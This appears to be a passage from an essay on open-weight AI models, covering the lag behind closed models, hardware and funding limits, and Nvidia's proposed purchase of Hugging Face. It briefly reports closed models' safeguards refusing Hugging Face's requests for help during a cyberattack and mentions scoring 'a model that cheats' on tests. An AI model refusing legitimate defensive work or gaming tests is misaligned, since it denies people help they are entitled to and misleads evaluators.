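The WeirdML team suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. If so, private tests better measure the real gap between open and closed models. However, testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a faulty set-up on those servers could lower the scores. Epoch AI also points out that closed developers do not release all their best models, so the true gap may be larger than any public comparison can show.

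A short lag helps researchers because they can examine the inside of a model that is nearly as capable as the closed ones. But if a team spends six months studying a model that was four months behind when they started, their paper describes abilities that closed models had ten months earlier.

The same short lag makes a dangerous ability harder to contain. If a closed model learns to break into a certain kind of network, and open-weight models follow four months later, defenders have only four months to prepare before anyone can download a model that can do the same. Once the weights are out, the community that published them can't recall them. A community could hold back its own model, but that wouldn't stop closed developers from carrying on as before or another group from publishing a similar model.

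Open weights can help defenders too. According to @IT, during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, closed frontier models' safeguards blocked the company's requests for help, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

Many researchers can't run the models behind the four-month figure. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up with at least 64 specialised chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model of any size scored three points below the leader, while the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A university department with one or two such chips is therefore much further from the frontier than the headline estimates suggest.

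### What public money can buy

In 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to a five-year project, led by Ai2, to build open models for science. That is less than the cost of training GPT-4, which Sam Altman said in 2023 was more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computation as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 about 24 times as much, though Epoch AI labels both figures speculative.

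Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model released in January 2026, took about a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4. That makes a publicly funded model near the frontier less far-fetched, but its developer would have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments as well as the final training run.

The companies can also afford to try again much more often. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of the year, or about $72 million an hour. The science foundation's five-year contribution would have covered roughly one hour of that. The spending is not a measure of training costs, because much of it goes on data centres that run models for customers. But a university has to compete with these companies for the same chips and engineers.

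Open communities therefore rely on companies to publish weights, which companies do for their own reasons. Nvidia's open models encourage people to buy its chips, and Alibaba's bring customers to its cloud service. A company can stop when its interests change. Meta published its Llama weights for years, then kept Muse Spark closed. Governments can interfere as well. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models.

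### Who owns the common website?

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and over 18 million people use it. Developers publish there because the users are there, and its software lets a programmer download a model by giving its name. It has less power than ICANN because other websites can host identical copies of a model, and Alibaba's ModelScope already offers many of the same ones. But a small developer that disappeared from Hugging Face would be much harder to find.

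Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. The purchase would make Nvidia the owner of a site to which it is already the largest contributor of open models and data.

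Nvidia could keep this promise and still favour itself, for example by accepting every model but putting those that run best on its chips at the top of the site's search results. Huang's announcement does not commit Nvidia to anything on search rankings and gives no outside body the power to check or enforce the promise. Nvidia does have a commercial reason to keep the site popular, because people who run more models generally need more chips.

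Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. In *It's Official*, Lilly (2026) quotes him as saying that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI". Huang resigned in November, about ten weeks after making his promise. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Delangue responded by pledging to keep fighting for open-source AI. He may mean it, but after the sale he will answer to whoever runs Nvidia.

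Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not gone through yet. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported in October that Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. In early December, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

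When the Internet Society tried to sell the .org registry, ICANN could refuse because its contract with the registry required ICANN's consent. No steward has a contract like that with Hugging Face, so blocking its sale is up to competition authorities. EleutherAI's Harness is less vulnerable to a change of owner, because volunteers who disliked the new management could copy the code and continue elsewhere. Copying Hugging Face's millions of models would cost far more, and the new site would still have to attract users.

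### Which jobs could they take on?

Open communities are well suited to maintaining testing software, publishing tests that others can repeat, and criticising the results. They could also settle some of the questions that make scores hard to compare. For instance, EleutherAI could hold a public discussion about how to score a model that cheats and add the agreed rule to its software. METR, the safety institutes and the companies could then use that rule without revealing any secrets.

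The communities would need steadier funding, because a steward has to keep correcting old tests after the volunteers who wrote them have lost interest. Governments could pay for this work at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Several funders would be better than one. Nvidia contributed $77 million to an Ai2 project that the National Science Foundation also funds, so even the leading fully open models depend partly on the company that wants to buy Hugging Face.

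Open research communities are poorly suited to confidential inspections, because a project that lets anyone join can't promise a developer that its unreleased weights will stay secret. They also have nothing that a closed developer needs to operate. If OpenAI refused to let METR test a new model, EleutherAI could publish a better test, but OpenAI would still decide whether METR could run it on the model.
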